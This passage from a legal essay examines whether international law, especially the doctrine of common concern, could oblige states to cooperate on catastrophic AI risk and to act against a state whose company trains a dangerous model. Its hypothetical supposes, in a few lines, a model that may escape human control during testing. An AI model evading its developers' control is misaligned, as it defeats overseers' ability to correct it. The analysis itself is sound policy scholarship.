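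Ahmad and Bogdanova trace Cottier's reasoning to the word "concern". He reads it as a call for joint action, so in his view a government that recognises a common concern also accepts that states need to cooperate on it. The other two duties exist because cooperation often fails. Each state has to act at home even if talks produce nothing, and when some states still do nothing, the others have to respond.

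The argument's weak point is inferring a duty to take part from the need for joint action. A government can agree that a problem needs joint action without promising to take part. Ahmad and Bogdanova concede that no international legal instrument has formally endorsed this inference, though they say scholars broadly agree on it.

Cottier also argues from the purpose of sovereignty. He draws on the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who saw the welfare of the people as a sovereign's defining responsibility. If a government cannot protect its people from a danger without the help of other governments, then working with them is part of its job. This is a good reason to cooperate, but it supports a duty that a government owes to its own citizens and does not explain why it should owe anything to the citizens of another state. Cottier also accepts that the principle compels no state to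 subscribe to it, so a government that refused to recognise AI risk as a common concern could apparently stay outside the scheme.

### The duty to cooperate

Part of this duty is already law. Under Article 56 of the UN Charter, members pledge to take "joint and separate action" with the UN on economic, social and human rights problems. *Co-Operation* (Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall, 2020) reports that some lawyers read the Charter's provisions together as a binding obligation to cooperate, but finds that neither the text nor its drafting records give the obligation specific content.

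Under the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, on which the International Court of Justice relied in 2025, states "have the duty" to cooperate in general, "shall" cooperate to maintain peace and security, and "should" cooperate in science and technology. This wording was a compromise between socialist and developing countries, which wanted a general legal obligation, and Western delegations, which did not want to give the impression that one existed. A government that did not want to cooperate over its AI industry could therefore argue that AI is a matter of science and technology, where the declaration's wording is weakest. Other states would reply that a danger of mass death is a matter of peace and security, where states "shall" cooperate.

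Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall conclude that states certainly have a minimum duty to engage with one another, and that what this duty requires depends on the field. The requirements are fairly well developed in environmental law. A University of Auckland paper on the 2025 climate opinion lists information sharing, notification and consultation as parts of meaningful cooperation. Good-faith negotiation is also part of it.

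The *Pulp Mills* case shows what these duties involve. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river shared with Argentina before following the procedure their river treaty required. The International Court of Justice explained that a state must give notice early enough for the other side to help ensure that the environmental assessment is complete and to judge the plan with all the facts, so notice after the decision is too late. In the earlier *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the court held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if one side insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it.

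These duties govern how states behave but do not guarantee that they agree. If the law required agreement, any state could veto a neighbour's project by withholding its consent. Arbitrators rejected such a veto in 1957, when Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees. France had to consult Spain in good faith and consider its interests, but it did not need Spain's permission. In *Pulp Mills*, the court held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina, but could have gone ahead once the negotiation period ended without agreement. Argentina got a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly, and the one mill that had been built stayed open.

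Ahmad and Bogdanova regard this focus on process as the main defect of the present duty. Under Cottier's remedy, states would have to consult in order to set up institutions that can solve the problem, and carry out their agreements on time. They would also have to take the common concern into account in related fields such as trade.

For AI, the first part would require a government to negotiate seriously about, for example, an international body that evaluates dangerous models. Sending officials to conferences would not be enough. Negotiators would have drafts to start from. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews existing instruments, proposes an AI safety treaty, and notes that many researchers consider current efforts insufficient.

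International water law already contains a duty to build institutions. Under a UN convention on shared rivers and lakes, states on the same watercourse must conclude agreements that set up joint bodies, according to an article by Attila Tanzi that Casalin (2022) summarises in *The Duty to Cooperate in International Law*. Such bodies can start with a narrow remit. European states set up a commission for navigation on the Rhine in 1815, and Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall describe how river commissions have since moved into energy, irrigation and environmental protection. States accepted the duty on rivers by treaty, however, whereas Cottier proposes deriving a similar duty from the recognition of a common concern alone.

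The second part, the duty to carry out what states have agreed, adds little to treaties, which are already binding. It could matter more for political declarations. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration can ignore it today without breaking the law. If Cottier's duty covered such promises, ignoring them would be unlawful, and governments might then sign fewer of them.

### The duty to act at home

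In 2014, Cottier and colleagues called the prospects of solving climate change through cooperation alone "dismal". This is the argument for a second duty besides cooperation, which Cottier's followers call "homework". Ahmad and Bogdanova define it as a state's obligation to take adequate steps in its own jurisdiction, within the limits of its resources and capability and in keeping with equity.

States already have to carry out their treaties, and under the 2025 opinion their duty to prevent environmental harm includes regulating private companies. Druzin and colleagues would add the duty they derive from the right to life. Cottier would add a new duty, to act at home, that depends on neither a treaty nor these other rules. He and his colleagues state this duty in the present tense in their 2014 paper, as if it were law, but they concede there that common concern does not yet oblige states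 to do more than cooperate. The duty to act at home is therefore best read as a proposal too.

Several governments have started on this homework without anyone calling it that. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, that the European Union and India have issued guidance, and that China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks. Guidance and frameworks would count only to the extent that developers follow them. Three binding laws are better candidates:

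- The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model from the market.
- California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report critical safety incidents. It also covers models that a company uses only internally.
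- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of the largest systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life.

International law attributes the acts of a country's regional governments to the country itself, so California's law would count towards the United States' duty to act domestically, although Congress could override that law.

None of the three laws requires a company to seek permission before training a model. The European rules apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market, which may be too late if the danger is that the model escapes during testing. Whether such laws are "adequate" would depend on how serious the danger is and on what the government could have done instead. A country with the world's leading developers and many experts could hardly argue that requiring companies to publish safety plans was the most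 it could do.

Homework can also include regulating conduct abroad. Cottier reads the case law since the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 as allowing this only if the conduct has a sufficient link to the regulating state's territory. Competition authorities, for example, may act against a foreign cartel that raises prices in their own market. For a common concern, Cottier would drop this requirement and ask instead whether the foreign conduct harms the common effort.

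The European AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, because the sale links them to the EU. Cottier's rule would make a difference for a foreign company that sold nothing in Europe and trained a dangerous model for its own use. The EU could claim authority over that company too, but it would have few practical ways to enforce its rules until the company wanted something from Europe.

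Cottier limits this power by requiring states to respect their existing treaties. A country that restricted imports of AI services because of how the developer had trained the model would still have to follow World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, including those against discrimination between trading partners. He admits that governments will use common concern as a cover for protecting their own industries, and that such protectionism is hard to distinguish from genuine action on a common concern. In 2012 he was confident that WTO dispute settlement could tell them apart. Since December 2019, however, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, which weakens this safeguard.

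### A hypothetical case

State A hosts a leading AI company that is about to train a new model. The company's tests of smaller versions suggest that the full model may escape human control. States B, C, D and E hear about the results and ask A for formal notice of the plans, a joint evaluation, and a delay until the evaluation is finished. A has no treaty on AI with any of them.

Under existing law, A must at least engage with the request. What else it must do depends on whether the customary duty to prevent harm covers this kind of danger. If it does, A must assess the risk, notify the states that might suffer, and consult them. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities, which are not a treaty, let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided that it shares as much as it can in good faith. A would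 use this exception, partly with good reason, since technical details could help someone else build the same model.

The four states have a weaker claim to a joint evaluation. In *Pulp Mills* the court let each state decide what its assessment should contain. B, C, D and E could point out that A had skipped an important test, but they could not insist that their own experts run the model.

The law of shared rivers helps them somewhat on the delay. According to Tanzi, a state that plans a project must suspend it during consultations with neighbours who have reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, but the neighbours can't veto it indefinitely. If the same rule applied to AI, A would have to hold the company back during the talks, and it would break the rule by letting the training start the day before the first meeting.

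A court might be less generous outside the law of rivers. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the United Kingdom from starting up the MOX nuclear fuel plant beside the Irish Sea. The tribunal called the duty to cooperate a fundamental principle for preventing marine pollution and ordered the two countries to exchange information and consult, but it did not stop the plant. State A could expect a similar ruling. After serious talks it could let the company proceed, though it would still have to take care to prevent harm.

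Now suppose that states have recognised catastrophic AI risk as a common concern and that Cottier's duties are law. The four states would no longer have to show that the model threatened them in particular, and A would have to inform every other state as well. The four would also have a stronger claim to a joint evaluation. Ahmad and Bogdanova, who apply the doctrine to grave human rights violations, say that the responsible state must provide information and cooperate with states that want to investigate. By analogy, A would have to cooperate with a serious evaluation. It could negotiate conditions, such as having a joint team work on the company's premises without copying anything, but a flat refusal would be a breach.

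The duty to cooperate would still not let the four states veto the training. Their best argument for a delay would be A's duty to act at home. A knows about the test results, has authority over the company and has the means to regulate it, so letting the training start on schedule seems inadequate. A might answer that the stronger security it had ordered around the model was enough. Cottier's account has no rule for choosing between such an order and a pause, and without an agreed institution to decide, each side would judge its own case.

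B, C, D and E would have the same duties as A. If B had a rival company with similar test results, B would have to restrain it too. A request for delay that applied only to A would look more like an attempt to compete with A than concern about the risk.

### Fairness

The example assumes that A has the model and the others only bear the risk, which is roughly the case today. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes some nations developing the most advanced AI while others struggle to build the infrastructure for basic use.

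Cottier would make a state's duty to act at home depend on its capability. He borrows this from the climate-law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under that principle, for instance, rich countries have promised developing countries about $100 billion a year in climate finance. For AI, the principle would divide countries differently. China has had lighter duties than the United States under the climate treaties because it counts as a developing country, but it could hardly claim lighter duties for AI, since it has leading developers and the means to regulate them. A country with no advanced AI developers would have much less to do, perhaps little more than monitoring large data centres and protecting its own networks.

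However, giving less capable states a lighter duty leaves a gap. A company could put its data centre in a small country with cheap electricity and hardly any officials who understand AI. The danger would be just as great, but the host's duty would be lighter. Cottier's duty to cooperate partly closes this gap. In their human rights example, Ahmad and Bogdanova expect a state that lacks resources to give accurate information and ask for help, and they expect others to provide that help in good faith. A host that could not evaluate a model would therefore have to ask someone who could, though it might not want to with a large investment at stake.

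Poorer countries may also want access to frontier models, which the two duties do not offer. They would probably see a right to be notified about dangerous models as a poor substitute. GCSP reports that India and many countries of the Global South care most about who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, anxiety about access has made middle powers less keen on strict governance.

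Some lawyers think the duty to cooperate requires more. Cottier and colleagues cite H. Hohmann, who holds that developed states must also transfer technology and give foreigners harmed by pollution equal access to their courts and agencies. Equal access to courts would suit AI well, since victims abroad could sue a developer where it has its money. Technology transfer is harder to apply to AI, because spreading the most capable models could spread the danger. States could more safely share models that had passed an evaluation, along with the skills to test them, but they would have to negotiate this, since neither duty clearly requires it.

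### Are the duties too vague to break?

A lawyer for State A would probably argue that it had consulted "in good faith" and taken "adequate" steps, rather than deny that the duties exist, and would ask the other side to prove otherwise. Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall acknowledge that the contours of the duty to cooperate are "not precisely defined", and that this affects how states carry it out.

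Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, whose work on pandemics and human rights Casalin summarises, thinks that a vague duty can still be enforced. She argues that states could be responsible for failing to work towards a system of cooperation at all. In her view, rich states might also be in breach if they give less than 0.7 per cent of national income in development aid, and poor states might be if they never ask for help. The aid figure is persuasive because it is specific, but it comes from a political target that most rich countries have missed for decades, and few of them would accept that missing it is illegal.

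*Pulp Mills* is better evidence because the court did find that a state had broken duties to inform and negotiate. But the treaty between Uruguay and Argentina named the body that Uruguay had to inform and set time limits for each step. The four states in the example have nothing like that to rely on.

The objection therefore holds for most disputes but not for the worst cases. A state that never answered the letter, lied about the test results or had no means of regulating its developers despite having the money and expertise to create them would be in breach on any reading. A state that allowed three months for evaluation when the others wanted a year probably would not be. Cottier and colleagues accept that common concern so far offers "little guidance as a rule of decision" in disputes between particular states, and expect more specific rules to follow in each field.

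For AI, national laws could supply some of that detail. If most countries with frontier developers required them to report serious incidents within days, a government that required no reports would struggle to argue that its own steps were adequate. The same comparison would not help the four states obtain their delay, because none of the three laws described above requires a developer to wait.

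## Could states act against a state that refuses?

Suppose State A consults B, C, D and E for two months and then tells them the training run will start on schedule. The four states still think the model may escape human control. Their possible responses range from a diplomatic protest to an attack on the data centre, and the legal requirements differ for each.

### Pressure that breaks no promise

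A state needs no legal justification for unfriendly acts that breach none of its obligations, which lawyers call retorsion. *Countermeasures*, part of the International Law Commission's commentary on the rules of state responsibility, lists embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic contacts as examples. B could protest and recall its ambassador, and C could end aid that it had never promised in a treaty. Neither would have to show that A had acted unlawfully, so neither would need the principle of common concern. Invoking it might still help politically, because A would find it harder to call the training run a domestic matter.

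Export controls would probably put more pressure on A. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and if D is one of those countries, it could stop selling to A. But Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally prohibits WTO members from banning exports to each other. If that rule applies between D and A, a ban on chips is not retorsion, and D needs one of the agreement's exceptions. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds since October 2022, and China started a WTO dispute over the controls that December.

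Export controls also work slowly. A's company already has the chips for its next model, so D's ban would mainly affect the models after it.

### Holding A responsible

To take most stronger measures, the four states must show that A has broken an obligation. Under the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A would not normally be responsible for what a private company does, only for its own failure to regulate the company.

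The four states could not rely on common concern alone and would have to say which duty A broke. If A had hidden the test results or refused to talk, they could point to the duties to notify and consult. But A did consult, so they would have to argue that it failed to take due care when it let the training go ahead.

A could reply that nothing has happened yet. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and the International Court of Justice applied this rule to the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. On that view, the four states would have a complete claim only after the model had escaped. The court's 2025 climate opinion helps them more, because the court accepted that failing to take appropriate action could itself be wrongful. They would still have to show that this reasoning applies to AI.

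The articles also determine who may complain. Article 42 covers injured states, such as a state owed the duty individually or one that the breach specially affects. It also treats all the other parties as injured if the breach radically changes the position of them all, as a breach of a disarmament treaty might. A treaty to pause AI training would probably qualify, since each party would stop only because the others did. If A had signed such a treaty and then broken it, B, C, D and E would all be injured states.

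Without such a treaty, states would probably have to rely on Article 48. It lets uninjured states invoke a breach if the duty protects the collective interest of a group to which they belong, or if it is owed to the international community as a whole. They may demand that the responsible state stop the breach and compensate the victims. Tomuschat (2019), in *Enforcement of International Law*, finds this power of "invocation" somewhat mysterious because it goes beyond a diplomatic reminder but involves no coercion.

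Tomuschat points to two cases that have made it clearer. In 2012, the International Court of Justice held that any party to the Convention against Torture could demand that another party stop violating it. Two years later, the court decided Australia's case against Japanese whaling without asking whether Australia had suffered an injury. Both cases rested on treaties, and the court had jurisdiction in both. The four states could sue A only if A had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the dispute, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general.

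### Countermeasures in the common interest

Dias (2024) describes countermeasures as otherwise unlawful acts that states may take, under strict conditions, in response to another state's breach. For example, if state A commits a breach, state B might suspend a treaty that lets A's airlines land at B's airports. The commentary on Article 22, on the UN website, limits countermeasures to steps that don't involve force.

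The Commission's main conditions are these:

- Before acting, the injured state must demand that the responsible state comply, and it must offer to negotiate.
- The measures must target only the responsible state, though they may affect others incidentally, such as companies that lose business.
- They must be proportionate.
- They must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The injured state must end them once the other state has complied, and suspend them if the breach has stopped and a court with binding powers is dealing with the dispute.

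Chatham House cites a dispute over the Danube as an example of a disproportionate countermeasure. Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water to its own power plant. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate, though it did not question the right to take countermeasures.

Two other limits would cause more trouble in the AI example. First, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If a court later found that A had broken no duty, B would have acted unlawfully. That risk is large because the duty is uncertain and A holds most of the evidence. Second, countermeasures may aim only to make the other state meet the obligation it broke. If A's only breach was a failure to notify, B would have to stop once A had sent the notice and repaired any harm, even if the training continued.

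All these rules concern injured states. In 2000 the Commission provisionally supported letting other states take countermeasures too, but a few influential governments objected. According to *Third-party countermeasures* (Dawidowicz, 2015), the Commission's rapporteur, James Crawford, did not want to endanger the articles as a whole, so he offered a compromise first suggested by the United Kingdom. The resulting Article 54 preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" without saying whether these include countermeasures. In its commentary, the Commission called state practice sparse and found "no clearly recognized entitlement" to take countermeasures in the collective interest.

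Its examples show why the practice is hard to interpret. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda because its government had committed genocide against its own people. In 1986 it immediately suspended the landing rights of South Africa's airline, contrary to an aviation agreement, to press for an end to apartheid. Britain stopped flights from Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1998 without the year's notice that their treaty required. It said that President Milosevic had forfeited his government's right to notice "on moral and political grounds", so it did not clearly claim a legal right to act. The Netherlands relied on a different rule when it suspended an aid treaty with Suriname in 1982, arguing that human rights violations had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which the treaty applied.

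Dawidowicz thinks the Commission underestimated how much state practice there was. He cites Syria, whose government many states punished from 2011 for its violence against its own people. They froze assets of President Assad and the central bank, which international law normally protects, and in September 2012 a group of 60 states urged others to follow. He concedes that governments rarely name the legal basis for such measures, but sees no other rule that could justify them. Katselli Proukaki, in *The Problem of Enforcement in International Law*, also critically examines the Commission's conclusion and adds examples of state practice that earlier writers missed. Supporters can now also cite a much bigger case, in which the European Union, the United States and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

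Governments have sometimes opposed in debate what they have done in practice. Tanzania told the General Assembly's legal committee that countermeasures threatened small and weak states, but Dawidowicz reports that it had itself taken them against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe. Even close allies disagree about whether other states may join a victim's countermeasures in response to a cyberattack. Schack reports that Estonia favours allowing this and New Zealand is open to it, while France rules it out for itself and Canada does not yet see enough practice to support it. These governments were discussing help for an injured state, which is a more modest claim than acting for humankind.

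Uninjured states therefore have an arguable right to take countermeasures, but the precedents do not fit State A well. They mostly concern massacres, invasions and repression that were already under way and visible to outsiders. In 2005 the Institute of International Law accepted countermeasures by uninjured states only where there is "widespread acknowledgment" of the breach. Dawidowicz thinks the law does not require this, though states usually meet the condition in practice. In A's case, other governments would have to agree that a few test results made the training run unlawful, and many would probably say they could not tell.

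The four states could plead necessity under Article 25 even if A had not breached any obligation. A state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Hungary used this argument to defend abandoning the dam project on the Danube. The court rejected it, partly because Hungary had not shown that the danger to the environment was imminent. The four states would also have difficulty showing that the danger was imminent unless A's tests were unusually clear.

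### Would common concern turn the right into a duty?

Cottier's third duty would go much further than Article 54. As Ahmad and Bogdanova explain, he considers existing rights to act insufficient because governments use them only when it suits their political and economic interests. Recognizing a common concern would require all states to take appropriate countermeasures against those that refuse to do their part. States could take these measures only where necessary, and they would have to give notice, act proportionately and openly, and accept review by a court.

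Making this a duty has some logic, because each state has a reason to leave enforcement to others, which is the problem that common concern is supposed to solve. If D stops selling chips to A, D's manufacturers lose money, while every country benefits from any reduction in the danger. A duty shared by all four states would make it harder for E to keep trading with A and take over D's customers.

The most developed version of this idea concerns human rights. Bogdanova (2022), in *Unilateral Sanctions in International Law and the Enforcement of Human Rights*, uses common concern to set conditions for legitimate economic sanctions. The violations must be grave and systematic, and other states may act alone only if the responsible government neither cooperates nor resolves the situation. Ahmad and Bogdanova describe this as a proposal about what the law should be.

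The proposal would be difficult to apply to AI. Torture is already illegal, so in Bogdanova's case the principle only has to settle who may respond. For AI, it would also have to establish the duty that A broke. A could also argue that it had cooperated by negotiating for two months, and the four states would need an agreed standard to show that this was not enough.

Critics argue that such sanctions can themselves violate human rights, because they often harm ordinary people. Ahmad and Bogdanova acknowledge this dispute but answer that neither side has said much about which rules could make sanctions legitimate. Many governments reject unilateral sanctions altogether. The General Assembly regularly adopts resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", usually by more than 100 votes to about 50, with most Western states opposed. States are therefore unlikely to accept a duty to impose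 such sanctions soon.

States have not attached such a duty to the common concerns they have recognised either. Tomuschat observes that environmental treaties, including the climate agreements, mostly rely on dialogue and persuasion for compliance, though he is unsure whether that will work.

Ahmad and Bogdanova also point out that the economies that could impose sanctions on states for withholding climate technology are its biggest source, so they would have to punish themselves. Similarly, with AI, the United States and China have the most economic power to punish State A but are also the countries most likely to be State A.

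### Using the exceptions in trade law

Trade measures raise a separate problem because the WTO has its own enforcement system. A member that wants to suspend trade concessions in response to another's breach of WTO rules needs the WTO's authorisation. Ahmad and Bogdanova therefore think that the general rules on countermeasures do not apply within that system. To restrict trade with A lawfully, B would normally have to use an exception in the trade agreements.

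Article XX of GATT allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, even if the exporting country has broken no rule. But a government may not use it for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing methods that spare sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim, under another part of Article XX, but faulted the United States for negotiating seriously with some exporting countries and not others. It approved the revised measure in 2001. B would similarly have to treat comparable developers alike, including its own, and should try to negotiate first. It would also have to show that refusing products containing A's model would reduce the danger. GATT covers only goods, but the WTO's agreement on services has a similar exception.

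B could not rely on Article XX simply to enforce A's international obligations. Mexico tried this when it taxed soft drinks to pressure the United States over its duties under the North American trade agreement. It defended the tax under paragraph (d), which allows measures needed to secure compliance with "laws or regulations". According to a digest of rulings printed with *Countermeasures*, a WTO panel rejected the argument in 2005 because the paragraph concerns action at the domestic level, and the Appellate Body agreed in 2006. Even if common concern became a binding principle, B could not use paragraph (d) to enforce it against A.

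Article XXI, on security, is broader. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In 1982 the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand banned imports from Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands, and other GATT members disputed whether the exception covered the ban. In 2019 a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may decide whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because the situation was not grave enough to count as an emergency.

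The four states would argue that an imminent loss of human control is an emergency. A would answer that a disagreement over test results is not comparable to war. D might not have to worry much about an unfavourable ruling, because it could appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case.

Ahmad and Bogdanova object that the security exception leaves states almost unlimited freedom and does not require their measures to be proportionate. They would use common concern to limit that freedom. The principle would then restrict D more than help it, and a government that already controls chip exports on security grounds would have little reason to adopt the principle.

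### The Security Council

Article 1(1) of the UN Charter makes it a purpose of the UN to take "effective collective measures for the prevention and removal of threats to the peace". Under Article 39, the Security Council decides whether such a threat exists. It does not have to find that anyone has broken the law, so this route avoids the greatest difficulty with countermeasures.

The Council could first call on A to delay the training run, as a provisional measure under Article 40. If A refused, the Council could order all UN members to cut trade, financial or communication links with A under Article 41. Those orders would prevail over members' duties under other treaties, including trade agreements.

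The Security Council can treat a non-military danger as a threat to the peace. In 2014 it described the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, though it imposed no sanctions. It could say the same of an uncontrolled AI system, whether or not states had called AI risk a common concern.

Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is the best precedent for general rules on AI. The Council feared that terrorists would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and existing treaties did not bind every state or deal fully with private groups. It therefore ordered all states to prohibit such groups from making or acquiring these weapons, and to control exports of related materials. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to license training runs above an agreed threshold and to stop developers from moving to countries without controls.

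Some governments complained in 2004 that the Council was making law for states that had not consented to it. The Council nevertheless adopted the resolution unanimously. Agreement was easier because the resolution targeted private groups and did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear weapons. A resolution on the most advanced AI would restrict companies in the United States and China, so both governments would be more likely to resist.

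Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision on sanctions, including sanctions against itself. A member involved in a dispute has to abstain only in certain votes on its peaceful settlement. The Council could therefore act against a small country that hosts a dangerous company if none of the five vetoes the decision, but it could not act against the United States or China without that country's agreement.

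If a veto blocked the Council, a rule the General Assembly adopted in 2022 would require it to meet within ten working days to debate the veto. The Assembly could also recommend collective measures, a power it has claimed since 1950. It could not order states to take them, and its recommendation would probably not excuse a state that broke a treaty with A.

Dawidowicz rejects some governments' argument that countermeasures by uninjured states would encroach on the Council's authority. He argues that the Council's job is to keep the peace, while countermeasures respond to a breach of law. He adds that states have often taken them without the Council's involvement, in several cases while it was already dealing with the crisis. A veto would therefore not automatically make countermeasures against A illegal, but they would still have to respond to a breach of law by A.

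### Why force is different

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The recognised exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a company's training run is not an attack, even if it might end in disaster.

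In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad, arguing that Iraq would have used it to make weapons to use against Israel. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. The four states would have a weaker case for bombing a data centre, because they would not claim that A planned to attack them. Cyber sabotage might also be prohibited, since many governments consider a cyber operation a use of force if it causes physical damage comparable to that of a bombing.

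Declaring AI risk a common concern in a treaty's preamble could not create an exception to the Charter's ban on force, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. The 2001 articles also exclude force from countermeasures.

Cottier came closest to suggesting otherwise in 2012, when he proposed that the principle of common concern include the "responsibility to protect", the idea that states should protect people from mass atrocities when their own government fails to do so. He wrote that the principle arguably obliged states to intervene, and gave NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya as the first case, though the Security Council had authorised force there. The responsibility to protect gives B no right to bomb a laboratory in A, because when governments endorsed it in 2005, they limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and left the use of force to the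 Council.

### A pretext for powerful states?

Many governments fear that if states had the power to enforce the common interest, strong ones would use it for their own ends. Dawidowicz recalls that Britain blockaded the Greek port of Piraeus in 1850 because Greece would not compensate one British subject for damage done by a mob. During the Commission's work on state responsibility, Botswana warned that a powerful state could use countermeasures against a weaker one that it disliked for other reasons. Tomuschat calls unilateral countermeasures for humankind "a dangerous weapon" and points out that only powerful states have the influence to act as humanity's protectors.

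AI makes this fear more reasonable. If B has a company that competes with A's, delaying A's company could be worth billions to B and might also give B's armed forces an advantage. Cottier expected opponents to call unilateral measures imperialism, but he argued that the difficulty of telling honest measures from selfish ones was no reason to reject the principle of common concern.

Dawidowicz has a better reply, based on how states have behaved. In his account, they have generally used countermeasures with good reason, usually after issuing joint statements, and have more often ignored grave breaches than invented them. Crawford added that if the law offered no peaceful means of enforcement, states might be under more pressure to use force.

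This record is only partly reassuring about AI. The states that froze Syrian assets did not expect to gain a valuable industry from Syria, but B could profit directly from holding A back. B would be more convincing if it had already imposed the same delay on its own developers, and if experts from countries without a competing company had examined A's test results.

In the 1990s, Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, Crawford's predecessor as rapporteur, proposed a stronger safeguard. Uninjured states could take full countermeasures only after a UN political body had considered the alleged breach and the International Court of Justice had then ruled on it. Other members of the Commission and many governments rejected the plan as incompatible with the Charter. Dawidowicz adds that the court's ruling would probably have come too late to stop a genocide. It would also come too late for a training run that lasts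 a few months. An expert panel could report within weeks if states had set it up in advance and A had agreed to admit it.

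## Would other rules of international law do the job better?

Most measures against State A depend on showing that A has broken a duty, and the four states cannot yet point to one under common concern. Older rules might supply one. Customary law obliges states to prevent serious harm to other countries, human rights treaties oblige them to protect life, and two conventions ban biological and chemical weapons, which an AI system might help someone make. States developed all of these rules for other dangers, and each covers only part of this one.

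### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The fullest account of this duty is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. B would therefore not have to argue that training an AI model is illegal.

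The Commission's definition of risk suits AI well because it includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Cottier's test for a common concern requires harm to be "likely", which is hard to show for an AI catastrophe. A could not plead ignorance either, because the Commission measures risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, and it expects governments to look for dangerous activities on their territory. In A's case, the company's own tests have already shown signs of the danger.

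Article 6 requires a state to make operators get permission before starting a hazardous activity, and Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If an operator breaks the terms of its permit, the state must act, and where necessary withdraw the permit. These rules are stricter than the AI laws of the European Union, California and South Korea, which require no such permission.

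The state owes due diligence, which the International Law Commission describes as the care expected of "a good Government", but it does not have to run the company's safety programme itself. A rich state with a capable administration has to do more than a poor one. Every state has to do more as the danger grows and must keep up with changes in technology.

Weak national laws do not excuse a state. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against the Union's merchant ships. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. In 1872 the arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral country's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The case was about neutrality in war, but the Commission used it to explain due diligence in general. By the same reasoning,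 A could not defend itself by saying that its laws gave it no power to stop the company.

The articles are not binding. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that the UN General Assembly only took note of them, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. The general duty to prevent harm is customary law, but a detailed rule such as prior permission binds A only if it has also become custom. Notification has a firmer basis because, according to McIntyre in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, the *Pulp Mills* judgment linked notice of new projects to the customary duty of due diligence.

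*Pulp Mills* also shows how hard it is to prove a lack of care. Uruguay lost on procedure, but the International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, that it had not breached its substantive duties, which included preventing pollution (summary of the judgment, 2010). The court saw "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence (quoted in Cariboni, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, 2010).

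In a draft commentary of June 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) proposed making such claims easier to prove by putting a greater burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place than on the states that complain, but it left that paragraph out of the final version. In *Pulp Mills* the court refused to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds, though it expected Uruguay to help with evidence in its possession. Bearing the burden of proof would be a serious problem for the four states, because A and its company hold almost all the evidence they would need, from test results to security logs.

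### Does the duty cover harm done through software?

Under Article 1, the 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to exclude harm from things like monetary policy. It explained that the activity must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality. A weapons stockpile meets this condition because it could explode by accident, but the possibility that someone will use the weapons in a war does not count.

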